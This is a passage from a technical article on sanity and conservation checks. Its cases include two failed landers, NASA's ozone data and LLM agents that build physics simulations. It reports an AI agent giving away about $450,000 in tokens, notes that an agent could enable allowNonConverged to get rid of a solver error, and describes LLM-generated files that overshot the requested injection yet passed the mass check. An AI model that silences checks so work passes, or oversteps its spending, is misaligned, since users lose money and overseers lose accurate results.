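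Cheng and colleagues applied the system to ten physical problems, and it recovered several known results. From seven properties of a fluid heated from below, it found the one-third power of the Rayleigh number, the standard measure of how strongly such a fluid is driven to circulate. That would be unlikely if the model had got the important dimensions wrong. But this is only indirect evidence that the model labels dimensions accurately, because it tests the final formula instead of each label. The evidence is also limited to well-known problems with carefully described variables.

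Smart contracts are harder to label because their variable names, such as `latestAnswer` for the price in the CAP Labs code, don't appear in physics references. AI Buckingham records whether each dimension comes from a library entry or only from the model's own reasoning. The Trail of Bits plugin could use the same distinction, since a label taken from Chainlink's page deserves more trust than one the model guessed from a variable's name.

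### Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens

Another expensive crypto mistake looked like a unit error but probably wasn't one. Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a social media account and a wallet in which its developer had put $50,000. A stranger had created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and given the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sent them to people who begged for money. When one of them asked for 4 SOL, about $320, it sent 52 million tokens, worth roughly $450,000 on paper.

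HODL FM reported one explanation from Branch, a user of the social network X. Branch said the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misplaced the decimal point by three places.

The developer, pashpashpash, gives a different cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because a tool call's name was over 200 characters long, and the new session started without the old conversation. The agent read its old transcripts and picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that it already owned millions of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, saw 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all.

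The developer's account is more convincing because the agent sent the wallet's entire balance. An error of three decimal places would have matched that balance exactly only by chance.

If that account is right, the tool result was true, and a dimension check would have passed both the balance and the transfer because both were in tokens. A balance check could have exposed the mistake, because the new balance should equal the old one plus the tokens bought. Treating all 52 million tokens as the purchase implies an old balance of zero, which the agent never checked. The agent could also have divided $300 by 52 million, which gives about 1/1,500 of the market price. At the market price, $300 would buy only about 35,000 tokens. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked the payment under either explanation.

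## Range checks that were missing or wrong: two failed landings

A wallet's owner can set a spending limit at any amount, but a limit on a measurement has to match real conditions, and engineers can leave it out or get it wrong. The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Mars lander Schiaparelli in 2016 after the onboard software calculated an altitude below ground level and acted on it. In 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its Moon lander Hakuto-R Mission 1 because the software rejected a correct altitude. Neither lander used a language model, but both had to act on sensor readings without a person checking them first.

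### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli was built to test landing technology for a later rover mission. Its inertial measurement unit sensed rotation and acceleration, and the software added up the rotation over time to work out which way the lander was pointing. A radar on the underside measured the distance to the ground.

*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of ESA's inquiry, reconstructs the descent. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than its inertial unit could measure, so the unit set a saturation flag. While the flag was set, the software assumed a steady rotation at the highest rate the unit could measure. The lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, so the calculated rotation kept growing while the real one reversed. The estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165°, nearly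 upside down.

Engineers believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured its duration when they accepted the unit. At 150° per second, a rate that preflight simulations had exceeded, the error would reach about 2° in 15 milliseconds and 165° in 1.1 seconds. The inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had been as short as the engineers thought.

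The swinging soon died down, and the radar worked properly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied the measured distance by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. Suppose the radar measured 4.0 km straight down:

- With the true orientation, the altitude is 4.0 × cos 0° = 4.0 km.
- With the estimated orientation, it is 4.0 × cos 165° = −3.9 km.

| Time on 19 October 2016 (UTC) | Event |
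|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute, and the inertial unit saturates soon afterwards |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar to calculate altitude for the landing |
| 14:46:49 | It releases the parachute and back shell, because the altitude is below the release limit |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
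| 14:47:28 | Schiaparelli hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

Schiaparelli's software shut off the thrusters once the sum of the lander's kinetic and potential energy fell below a threshold. The calculated height of −3.6 km gave a potential energy of about −13,000 joules per kilogram on Mars. Even at the speed at which the lander hit the ground, its kinetic energy was only about 11,000 joules per kilogram, so the total was far below zero.

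The thrusters therefore fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. They were supposed to shut off 1.8 metres above the ground (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022, *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design*). While the lander fell, the software switched on the instruments meant for use on the surface.

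### The checks Schiaparelli had and the ones it needed

Schiaparelli's software ran a consistency check that compared the changes in speed and altitude measured by the radar with those from the inertial unit, and the check failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had planned only for a faulty radar, and the software had no check on the lander's estimated orientation. Since the lander couldn't land without radar, they had programmed the software to use it after the time limit even if the check was still failing.

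A rule that altitude can't be negative would have exposed the fault. So would the radar echoes, because an upside-down lander would have pointed its radar at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen recommends five checks for future landers:

- The orientation must be plausible.
- The altitude must not be negative.
- The vertical acceleration in the final descent must not exceed gravity.
- The altitude must not go from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second.
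- The altitude or acceleration must fit the timeline calculated before the flight.

The timeline check would have had a large discrepancy to detect, because the engineers expected touchdown at 14:48:05, 71 seconds after the thrusters shut off.

Even the rule against negative altitudes depends on what "altitude" means. Height above the ground can't be negative, but maps of Mars give elevation relative to a reference level, and Schiaparelli's target was 1.45 km below it. If the software had applied the rule to elevation, it would have rejected correct values near the end of the descent.

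Rejecting the false altitude wouldn't have been enough to land the spacecraft, so the inquiry also asked for back-up modes. Schiaparelli had very little spare equipment, but its radar data was usable. The radar had one central beam and three outer beams, each tilted by 20°. Over level ground, the outer beams measure equal distances when the lander hangs straight and unequal distances when it tilts. The inquiry thought the software could have used the radar to find the lander's tilt and might still have landed it.

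### Hakuto-R at the crater rim

The Hakuto-R lander began its descent from about 100 km on 26 April 2023, Japan time, and crashed. ispace (2023) published its analysis of the flight data a month later. The lander estimated its altitude with an inertial unit and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder. At first the two sources agreed, as SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing.

Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater. The ground below dropped by about 3 km, and the rangefinder correctly measured a sudden rise in altitude. The software had a filter that rejected any altitude too far from its own estimate, so it classified the rangefinder as broken and stopped using its readings.

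When the altitude estimate reached zero, the lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending at about 1 metre per second. At that speed, the remaining 5 km would have taken about 83 minutes, but the lander ran out of fuel, fell and hit the Moon at more than 100 metres per second. The crater rim accounts for only 3 km of the error, and ispace doesn't explain the rest. One possible cause is drift, which builds up in an inertial estimate when nothing corrects it.

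Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the filter was there to make the control system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The original landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where a sudden 3 km jump would have been much more suspicious. The company moved the landing to Atlas Crater after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations didn't adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Mehta writes in *Moon Monday #129* that the final choice of site came a month before the launch in December 2022. The American company Draper developed the software, but ispace took the blame because it had set the requirements.

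### How a filter decides that a reading is wrong

A standard test for rejecting readings appears in Carpenter and D’Souza (2018), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook. ispace's account doesn't give a formula for its own filter, but the standard test shows how such a filter can go wrong. For a single reading, it calculates

m² = r² / (P + R)

where r is the reading minus the value the software expected, P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of that expected value, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. The software rejects the reading if m² is above a threshold.

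Suppose the estimated altitude is uncertain by 50 metres and the rangefinder by 10 metres. Then P + R = 2,500 + 100 = 2,600. With a threshold of 9 for m² (three standard deviations), the software rejects any reading more than 153 metres from the estimate. A jump of 3,000 metres gives m² ≈ 3,460.

That score is overwhelming evidence of a problem, but, like the failed tank balance, it doesn't show where the problem is. P and R account for a cliff only if an engineer includes it. If the engineers had allowed for terrain with an uncertainty of 1,000 metres, m² would have been 8.98 and the reading would have barely passed. But a broken rangefinder could then have been wrong by almost 3 km and still passed. A map of the route would work better, because the software can add the expected drop to its prediction and keep the tight limit.

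*Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out that a delay can also lead a filter to reject an accurate measurement. If a lander is descending at 100 metres per second, an altitude reading that arrives two seconds late is 200 metres too high, and the filter in this example would reject it.

### The same blind spot in both landers

| | Schiaparelli | Hakuto-R |
|---|---|---|
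| Distance sensor | Correct | Correct |
| Software's own estimate | Orientation wrong by about 165° | Altitude too low by about 5 km |
| Result of comparing the two | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| What the software did | Combined the good distance with the bad orientation | Rejected the good distance and kept the bad altitude |

One lander accepted an impossible value and the other rejected a true one, but the designers of both had made much the same assumption. They had prepared for a faulty distance sensor but not for a faulty estimate.

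Adding the wrong check can also make a lander fail. The Schiaparelli inquiry proposed a check for sudden changes in altitude, which is close to the filter that caused Hakuto-R to crash. Height above the ground can jump by 3 km without the lander rising, if the ground falls away beneath it, so a large jump justifies only looking for an explanation. A negative height justifies rejecting the value outright, because a flying lander can't be below the ground.

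### The ozone readings that NASA kept

The NASA scientists who processed the satellite data on the ozone hole dispute a well-known story about another rejected true reading. In that story, a NASA satellite detected the hole over Antarctica first, but its software threw away the low readings as errors. British scientists then discovered the hole from the ground and published their finding in May 1985.

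NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured ozone in Dobson units, where 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick. The software flagged any value below 180 units as doubtful but kept it. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, prints a letter from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team, defending that limit. McPeters explains that nobody had reported a reliable measurement so low before 1983, and that a few of the instrument's 50 million measurements a year were bound to be bad. He traces the myth that the software discarded the low values to a colleague who wasn't involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer on television.

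Bhartia and McPeters (2018) give another reason for the flags in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The software calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 units, and the software couldn't reliably process values far outside that range.

Because of a backlog, the team didn't process the readings for October 1983 until the middle of 1984 (accounts differ on whether it was June, July or August). The number of flags rose sharply, and the team noticed within hours. It then compared the satellite's readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed under 180. The station was wrong, because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The British readings weren't in the shared archive. In October 1984 the South Pole station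 sent data directly to the team, and this time its readings agreed with the satellite's. The team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that December, five months before the British paper came out.

Joe Farman, who led the British work, was less forgiving. A reader's comment under Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, quotes an interview in which Farman said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and "no-one was actually told". The conference summary is strong evidence that NASA found the low values before reading the British paper. But Farman's practical point still holds. Software that rejects readings should report how many it has rejected, because a sudden rise in rejections is itself a finding.

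### Choosing a bound

The safest bounds come from physical laws and definitions. They rarely reject a true value if the programmer applies them to the right quantity, but they let many wrong ones through. A rule against negative heights would have caught Schiaparelli's −3.9 km, but not Hakuto-R's false zero.

The true value can exceed what an instrument can measure, so a reading at the upper limit means "at least this much". Schiaparelli's software used the limit as the actual rate, when it should have treated the rate as unknown and the orientation as increasingly uncertain. The opposite mistake is to assume that values beyond the limit can't be real. NASA's ozone team avoided this by extending its standard profiles below 200 units so that the software could process the low values. Later maps, made with better profiles, showed that the extension had caused only small errors.

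Bounds from past data are usually the tightest, so they catch the most errors. But they also reject the first correct readings of something new, such as an ozone hole. Bounds from simulations have the same weakness, since simulations cover only what their designers thought to include. Schiaparelli's engineers underestimated how much the lander would swing under its parachute because their model left out effects that NASA had seen in its own tests and flights.

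A check should flag values outside a bound of this kind, like the readings that Long and Dutton class as "extremely rare". The number of false alarms depends on how often unusual values are correct. Engineers should also record the conditions the bound assumes. If ispace's filter had included the note "assumes a plain", moving the landing site to a crater would have been an obvious reason to revisit the filter.

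### After the rejection

Once a system rejects a reading, it needs another source for the same quantity. Hakuto-R fell back on its own estimate, which couldn't settle the disagreement because it was one of the two conflicting values. A separate source can also be wrong, as the South Pole station was. NASA's team also saw that the satellite's readings from the rest of the world looked normal, which made a general instrument fault less likely.

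The system should also limit how long it can reject a sensor. A single odd reading could be a glitch, but if a lander is descending at 50 metres per second and the rangefinder's readings fall by 50 metres every second, the rangefinder is probably working and the software should treat its own altitude estimate as suspect. Hakuto-R's estimate also became impossible by itself, because a lander that keeps descending at 1 metre per second for a minute after reaching zero altitude would be 60 metres below the surface.

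Schiaparelli had a time limit, but when it expired, the software went ahead with the same bad orientation. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a switch with three settings for each type of measurement: apply the usual test, always reject, or always accept. They also recommend keeping a back-up estimate that measurements never change, so that the system can restart from it. Hakuto-R stayed in contact until it crashed, and a radio signal reaches the Moon in just over a second, so controllers could in principle have forced the software to accept the rangefinder's measurements. Signals to Mars take minutes, so the software there has to handle such cases without their help.

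The system needs a safe action to take until the disagreement is resolved. NASA's ozone team could keep the flagged data and wait months for better evidence. A lander can't wait that long, but it can delay steps that it can't undo. Schiaparelli was descending steadily under its parachute at 3.7 km, and keeping the parachute for a few more seconds would have done little harm compared with releasing it by mistake. An AI agent with a doubtful tank level is usually in an easier position, since it can leave the pump off while it gets a second reading.

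## Conservation checks on a simulation: an agent that models underground carbon dioxide storage

An agent that simulates an underground reservoir can check whether the simulated mass balances, even if nobody has filled the reservoir yet and there are no sensor readings to compare with. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a workflow in which a language model helps turn a written request into a simulation of underground carbon dioxide storage. The workflow rejects any run whose mass doesn't balance, but during development it produced some simulations that passed this check while injecting gas at five times the requested rate.

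### From one cell to the whole reservoir

The workflow uses GEOS, an open-source program that simulates how fluids move through rock and how the rock deforms. GEOS divides the rock into cells and applies conservation of mass to each one. GEOSX's *Compositional Multiphase Flow Solver*, which documents an earlier version, gives the law as an equation with three terms: mass building up, mass flowing away and mass coming from a source. For one cell over one time step, it becomes

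final mass − initial mass + outflow − inflow − source = 0

Now add up this equation over all the cells. Mass that leaves one cell enters its neighbour, so it appears once as an outflow and once as an inflow, and the two cancel. That leaves only the sources and the flows across the outer boundary. The simulator solves the equation approximately, so the total can differ slightly from zero:

residual = (final mass − initial mass) − (inflow − outflow + sources)

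This is the tank balance from earlier, plus a term for mass that enters inside the model, for example through a well. To judge whether a residual is large, we divide it by a suitable scale:

relative residual = |residual| / scale

Suppose a well injects 864,000 kg into a closed reservoir and the stored mass rises by 863,950 kg. The residual is −50 kg, or about 0.006% of the injected mass.

### Why the residual isn't zero

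The tank balance needed a tolerance because instruments have errors. A simulation needs one because computers round numbers and solve equations approximately.

*1D Mass Balance*, a guide from the makers of the river simulator Flood Modeller, gives the precision of single-precision numbers as about 7 significant figures and that of double-precision numbers as about 15. Near 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart. If a program stores a mass of 100,000,000 kg in single precision and adds 3 kg, the result rounds back to 100,000,000 kg. After 10,000 such steps, the stored mass is 30,000 kg too low. Shorter time steps make this worse because each one adds less mass.

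Otherwise, shorter steps usually improve the balance. They also limit the error when injection stops partway through a step. If a simulation with one-day steps keeps injecting until the end of the step, it can add almost a full day of extra gas, which is nearly 10% of a 10-day injection but only 0.07% of a four-year one. Taverniers and colleagues avoid this error by ending a time step exactly when injection stops.

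The mesh (the division into cells) can affect the mass error because the program estimates how much each cell holds. Flood Modeller, for example, calculates volume by multiplying the average area of two river cross-sections by the distance between them. Its documentation lists approximations in volumes and flows among the causes of small mass errors.

The solver's settings impose another limit. GEOS starts each time step with a guess, calculates the residuals in the cells, improves the guess and repeats. By default, it stops when the scaled residual falls to one part in a million, according to GEOS's *Solution Strategy*. If it can't reach that tolerance, it halves the time step and tries again. If it still fails after two cuts, it ends the run with an error. The `allowNonConverged` setting lets it continue anyway, so an agent that turned this on to get rid of the error could finish a simulation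 whose cells don't balance.

The tolerance therefore has to suit the simulator. Flood Modeller's guidance is to investigate errors close to 10% or above, and not to expect errors much below 1%, because its default flow tolerance is about 1%. In a GEOS run that normally balances to one part in a million, a 1% error would be a serious warning sign. One way to set the tolerance is to run a trusted case with several meshes and time steps, then allow slightly more than the largest residual. Taverniers and colleagues use fixed tolerances that don't depend on the mesh or time step, and list calibration as future work.

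A simulation can conserve mass perfectly and still be inaccurate. In *A general mass‐conservative numerical solution for the unsaturated flow equation*, Celia, Bouloutas and Zarba (1990) compared ways of simulating water soaking into soil. One standard form of the flow equation lost or gained a lot of mass and put the water at the wrong depth. Another conserved mass perfectly, but they warn that this "does not guarantee good solutions", because the calculated moisture could still oscillate.

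Taverniers and colleagues deliberately caused a similar failure. They raised the first time step of a simulation from about 17 minutes to 11.6 days and turned off a safeguard in the solver. The run finished and passed every physics check, but its results differed from the original run's by up to 8.57%, well over the 1% limit for reproducing it.

### What to divide the residual by

A badly chosen scale can make a good simulation look inaccurate. Suppose a flood passes through a simulated river, the river ends up holding only 100 m³ more water than at the start, and the residual is 500 m³. Dividing the residual by the change in stored water gives an error of 500%.

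| Scale | Amount | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|
| Net change in stored water | 100 m³ | 500% |
| Most water in the river at any time | 1,000,000 m³ | 0.05% |
| Total inflow | 5,000,000 m³ | 0.01% |

The 500% is meaningless because it comes from dividing by the net change, which is close to zero whenever a river returns to its starting level. Flood Modeller therefore divides by the largest volume stored during the run. This works poorly for repeated tides, because an error of 0.1% in one cycle adds up to 10% after 100 cycles, even though the river returns to the same state each time. Dividing by the total inflow works better there because the total grows with every cycle.

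Dividing the residual by too large a scale hides real errors. If a reservoir already holds 10 billion kg of carbon dioxide and a simulation loses all of a new 864,000 kg injection, the residual is less than 0.01% of the stored mass but 100% of the injected mass.

But the injected mass is zero in a run that only monitors a reservoir, so dividing by it is impossible. Programmers often set a floor, the smallest value the scale can take. In one of the carbon dioxide simulations, the solver's tolerance is 10⁻⁸ and the floor is 100 kg, so a nearly empty cell can be off by 10⁻⁶ kg. Without the floor, a cell holding a milligram would have to balance to within 10⁻¹⁴ kg. The floor has to suit the problem, since 100 kg would be far too large for a laboratory sample weighing half a kilogram.

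### From a sentence to a simulation

The workflow divides the job between a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ordinary code:

1. It retrieves GEOS documentation and similar input files. The language model extracts the geometry, fluids, operating controls and duration from the request.
2. The model chooses how to build the mesh, and code sets its size.
3. Code writes the parts of the input file that it has rules for, including the injection schedule, and the model writes the rest. Code also calculates values such as the water pressure at each depth.
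4. Code checks the input file.
5. GEOS runs the simulation.
6. Code checks the saved results.

Fixed rules decide which step comes next. A second, smaller language model only writes a commentary on progress.

Step 4 includes three kinds of checks. A schema check tests the file's structure. Admissibility checks test whether its values are physically possible and compatible with one another, for example that the rock's density is positive. Input-fidelity checks compare the file with the request.

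After the run, a set of tests that Taverniers and colleagues call the physics gate examines the results. For carbon dioxide injection, it includes these:

- The increase in stored carbon dioxide matches the amount injected minus the amount produced.
- The stored mass doesn't fall during injection.
- Pressure and fluid density are positive.
- The fractions of pore space that the fluids fill lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
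- Free gas stays out of the sealing layers.
- The pressure near the well and the movement of the ground fit the injection.

Each check returns PASS, WARN or FAIL, or SKIP if it doesn't apply. The gate passes a run only if at least one check applies and every check that applies returns PASS. If the data for a required check is missing, the run can't pass, and the gate reports INCOMPLETE unless another check gives a worse verdict. The workflow accepts a simulation that passes both the gate and all the fidelity checks.

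After a FAIL with a diagnosis, the workflow can correct the input file and run GEOS again, at most twice. A WARN or INCOMPLETE doesn't start a repair, but the workflow still doesn't accept the result. If GEOS itself stops with an error, the workflow has a separate limit of 20 corrections, or 18 for severe errors, before it asks a person to look.

Repairs can also break an input file. In an early version of the workflow, the language model rewrote a whole file to remove some warnings about events. The rewrite also removed the event that triggers the solver, so GEOS exited without simulating anything. The workflow now allows only small edits to input files that a user supplies, and it checks that the rest of the file still works.

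### What the tests found

Taverniers and colleagues tried four ways of preparing the input, each on two problems: a plume of gas rising through rock, and a reservoir with two wells. They turned off automatic repair and made 10 attempts at each problem with each method, 80 in all.

| How the workflow prepared the input | Valid file structure | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
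| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that also repairs the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that also calculates the starting conditions and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Every row used the same checks, so the table measures only the preparation. In the third row, all 10 plume files had the wrong starting pressure and temperature. In nine of the 10 two-well files, the well pressures didn't have the requested relation to the pressure in the rock, and the tenth broke a pressure limit. A workflow that checked only the structure of the files would have sent all 20 to the simulator.

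The perfect score in the last row probably overstates how well the workflow would handle new requests, because its developers used the same two problems while writing the rules.

In a smaller experiment, Taverniers and colleagues turned off the input checks and put seven errors into a working file, one at a time. GEOS did not start with four of them. It ran with the other three, and the physics gate caught only one of those, a rock whose pores took up 180% of its volume.

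One of the two that got through gave the rock a negative density, which is impossible, but the gate checked only the fluid's density. In the other, the caprock (the dense layer that keeps the gas from rising) let fluid through as easily as the storage layer. The results matched those of the correct file over the simulated period, so a tighter tolerance on the results wouldn't have exposed the mistake, but comparing each layer with the request would have.

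The gate did better when the researchers gave it bad numbers directly. It caught all 15 planted violations and raised no false alarm on the one unchanged case, though one correct case is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### A perfect balance of the wrong amount

Suppose a user asks the agent to inject 1 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 10 days. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, so the reservoir should gain 864,000 kg. The agent confuses grams with kilograms and enters a rate of 0.001 kg/s. GEOS injects 864 kg and stores 864 kg.

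| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The rate with the required number format | Pass |
| Mass balance | 864 kg stored with 864 kg injected | Pass |
| Input fidelity | 0.001 kg/s in the file with 1 kg/s in the request | Fail |
| Output fidelity | 864 kg stored with 864,000 kg requested | Fail |

The residual is exactly zero even though the result is wrong by a factor of 1,000. If q is the rate in the file and t is the duration, the simulation injects q × t and stores q × t, so the residual is zero for every value of q, and a tighter tolerance wouldn't catch the error. The wrong number was on both sides of the comparison, as it was in the fuel checks on Flight 143.

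The simulator can't detect the mistake either, because 0.001 kg/s is a possible rate. GEOS expects mass rates in kilograms per second, according to its *Input Files*. A user can write `[g/s]` after a value to have a separate program convert it first, but that program doesn't check whether the unit suits the input. A dimension check would also miss the mistake, since grams per second and kilograms per second have the same dimension.

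A program could also confuse moles with mass, because GEOSX counts its fluids in moles unless the user sets a flag for mass. A mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 g, so a program that took the requested 1 as one mole per second would inject about 38,000 kg in 10 days, and the totals would still balance.

The real case in Taverniers and colleagues' work was an error of this kind. The request was to inject 2 kg/s of carbon dioxide for 1,460 days, a total of 252,288,000 kg, and then monitor without injection until day 3,650. The generated files used 5 or 10 kg/s and didn't stop the injection at day 1,460, but the mass-balance check still passed. At 10 kg/s for the full 3,650 days, the reservoir would receive 12.5 times the requested amount.

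### Comparing the simulation with the request

Taverniers and colleagues added code to build the injection schedule, along with checks before and after the simulation. Before the run, the workflow compares the rate, substance, units, and start and stop times in the input file with the request. After the run, it checks that the stored carbon dioxide had increased by within 1% of the requested 252,288,000 kg when injection stopped. During the monitoring period that follows, the stored mass may change by no more than 1% of the requested mass. Using the requested mass as the denominator avoids dividing by a number near zero, since nothing enters the reservoir during monitoring.

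Five new runs passed all these checks. The largest error when injection stopped was about 160 kg, and after that, the stored mass changed by less than 10 g. A tolerance of 1% would have allowed an error of 2.5 million kg, so the developers could use a much tighter tolerance without rejecting any of these runs.

The workflow needs both comparisons. If an agent enters 2 kg/s for 5 days instead of 1 kg/s for 10, the reservoir still holds the requested 864,000 kg on day 10, so only the comparison of rates and times reveals the mistake. If the agent deletes the event that starts the injection, the file can still contain the right rate, but the stored mass would show that nothing was injected.

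Some of the workflow's comparisons are much looser. Its check on permeability, a measure of how easily fluid passes through rock, accepts the file if at least one value is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. This catches an agent confusing darcies with millidarcies, which differ by a factor of 1,000, but it misses a file that gives the caprock the storage layer's permeability, because the storage layer's own value is still correct.

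The comparison also depends on the language model in this workflow correctly extracting the numbers from the user's request. If it turned "1 kg a second" into 0.001 kg/s and a check used that number as its reference, the file and the results would both match it. An agent could reduce this risk by showing the user the implied total before the run. Someone who expects 864 tonnes is likely to notice 864 kg.

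Taverniers and colleagues also tried a language model as a critic that reads the request and the input file together. They tested it on 12 pairs of files, each with one correct file and one that contradicted the request in a way the existing checks missed. The critic caught all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the correct files and sent the other 11 to a person for review. The researchers left it out of their main tests, which seems right because sending nearly every file to a person would save almost no work.

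### Collisions, falling objects and lost energy

A simulation should conserve other quantities besides mass. *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write programs that simulate moving objects from a description. Its checks use positions and speeds from the simulator instead of the video, because a video can look smooth even when the simulated motion breaks a conservation law.

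| Scene | What the check measures | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Total momentum (mass times velocity) | A change of at most 5% of the initial momentum |
| Free fall | Acceleration | Within 5% of gravity, g |
| Object sliding down a slope | Acceleration | Within 5% of g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where θ is the slope's angle and μ measures friction |
| Elastic collision (no energy loss) | Kinetic energy | At least 95% remains |
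| Inelastic collision | Kinetic energy lost | Within a range set for the scene |
| Soft objects and fluids | Energy | It never rises |

The momentum check also has the near-zero problem. If two 1 kg balls approach each other, each moving at 2 metres per second, their momenta cancel and the initial total is zero. Any rounding error is then infinitely large relative to that total. The sum of the magnitudes of the two momenta, 4 kg m/s, would be a safer scale.

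The free-fall check can find a wrong input that a conservation check would miss. If a program sets gravity to 50 m/s², a falling ball can still conserve energy, because it gains speed at the rate that gravity requires. The free-fall check compares the ball's acceleration with the Earth's 9.81 m/s² and accepts only values from about 9.3 to 10.3 m/s². Like the comparison with the user's request, it works because the reference comes from outside the simulation.

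For cloth, water and other things that lose energy as they move, there is often no exact amount of energy that should remain, so the check is that total energy never rises unless something outside adds it. The total has to include gravitational potential energy as well as kinetic energy, since a falling object speeds up without creating any energy.

In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a program simulates a bouncing ball with a restitution of 1.4, which means the ball's speed just after a bounce is 1.4 times its speed just before. Rebound height is proportional to the square of the speed, so a ball dropped from 1 metre would rise to 1.96 metres and then to 3.84. A check that the ball's energy never increases rejects this at the first bounce. The corrected program uses 0.85, which gives a first rebound of 0.72 metres.

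The rule would also accept a restitution of 0.3 and a rebound of 9 centimetres, which is physically possible but wrong if the user asked for a bouncy ball. For a ball on a trampoline, the benchmark separately requires the first rebound to reach 60% to 95% of the starting height. Experts wrote 436 such tests from the descriptions, without seeing any program's answer.

The published rule for elastic collisions has the opposite gap, since it requires at least 95% of the kinetic energy to remain but sets no upper limit. Read literally, it would pass a collision that created energy. An allowed range of 95% to 105% would close the gap.

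Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, passed an average of 35.3% of the momentum, acceleration and energy checks on rigid objects and mechanics, counting only programs that ran. A system that Xie and colleagues built from three specially trained models passed 81.4%. Newer models may well do better than either, but these results show how often a program can run without errors and still get the physics wrong. The system's error-correcting model runs only after a crash, so it never repairs a program that runs smoothly but simulates a ball bouncing higher each time.

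## Agents that test their own simulations: AutoMOOSE, the Judge Agent and GRACE

A simulation can finish normally and still break a physical law, so crashes can't be the only trigger for repairs. Three systems from 2026 test each simulation against physics and respond when a test fails. They work on materials, general scientific computing and particle detectors. Someone has to write each test to suit the equations it applies to.

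### Two equations that need different tests

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that write, run and test simulations with MOOSE, an open-source physics program. The agents simulate two processes. In the first, the larger crystals (grains) in a piece of copper grow by consuming the smaller ones. In the second, a mixture of iron and chromium separates into iron-rich and chromium-rich regions. Both processes lower the material's free energy, F, but they follow different equations.

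Grain growth follows the Allen–Cahn equation:

∂η/∂t = −L δF/δη

Here η is 1 inside one grain and 0 outside it, L sets how fast η changes, and δF/δη measures how F would change if η rose slightly at one point. η can change at one point without an offsetting change elsewhere.

The alloy follows the Cahn–Hilliard equation:

∂c/∂t = ∇·(M∇w), where w = δF/δc

Here c is the fraction of chromium and M describes how easily atoms move. The right-hand side is the net flow of chromium into a point, so any chromium a point gains comes from its neighbours. If nothing crosses the outer boundary, the total amount of chromium never changes.

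An agent that confuses the two can reject a correct simulation. For a single grain variable with the same value everywhere and the constants set to 1, AutoMOOSE's energy formula gives δF/δη = η³ − η. If η starts at 0.5, this is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375, so η rises and continues until it reaches 1. The total of η over the box has then doubled, as it should, but a conservation check with a tolerance of one part in 100,000 would reject the result.

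If c starts at 0.5 everywhere, w is also the same everywhere and nothing flows. Small variations in c can make the alloy separate, for example into equal halves with c = 0.2 and c = 0.8, but the average of c is still 0.5.

Using a grain test on the alloy is just as bad. In the grain test, a rising count suggests an error, because existing grains can merge or vanish but new ones shouldn't appear. The alloy starts out nearly uniform and then forms separate chromium-rich regions, so a correct run would fail the test.

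### AutoMOOSE's Skeptic

AutoMOOSE's checker, the Skeptic, selects its tests according to the equation and reports a likely cause with each failure.

| Simulation | Test | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copper grains | The run reaches its end time | The solver broke down, often because of too large a time step |
| Copper grains | The number of grains never rises | False grains, or a counting error |
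| Copper grains | The run starts with the requested number of grains | Faulty starting conditions |
| Copper grains | Grains disappear at the rate the growth law predicts | The run was too short |
| Iron–chromium | Total chromium drifts by at most 10⁻⁵ of its value | The solver didn't converge or doesn't conserve mass |

For the alloy, the Skeptic also tests that the free energy falls overall and that the two regions approach their known equilibrium compositions.

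After some failures, a separate recovery program changes the input and runs the simulation again. It can halve the first time step, lengthen the run or refine the mesh. It makes at most three attempts, and each corrected run must pass every test. If the program doesn't recognise the problem, it tells the user. Manna and colleagues tested parts of this program on real logs but haven't yet tested the whole loop at scale.

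The one alloy run passed. Its total chromium drifted by 6.3 parts per million, and its two regions ended at 23.9% and 82.6% chromium, close to the expected 23.6% and 82.3%.

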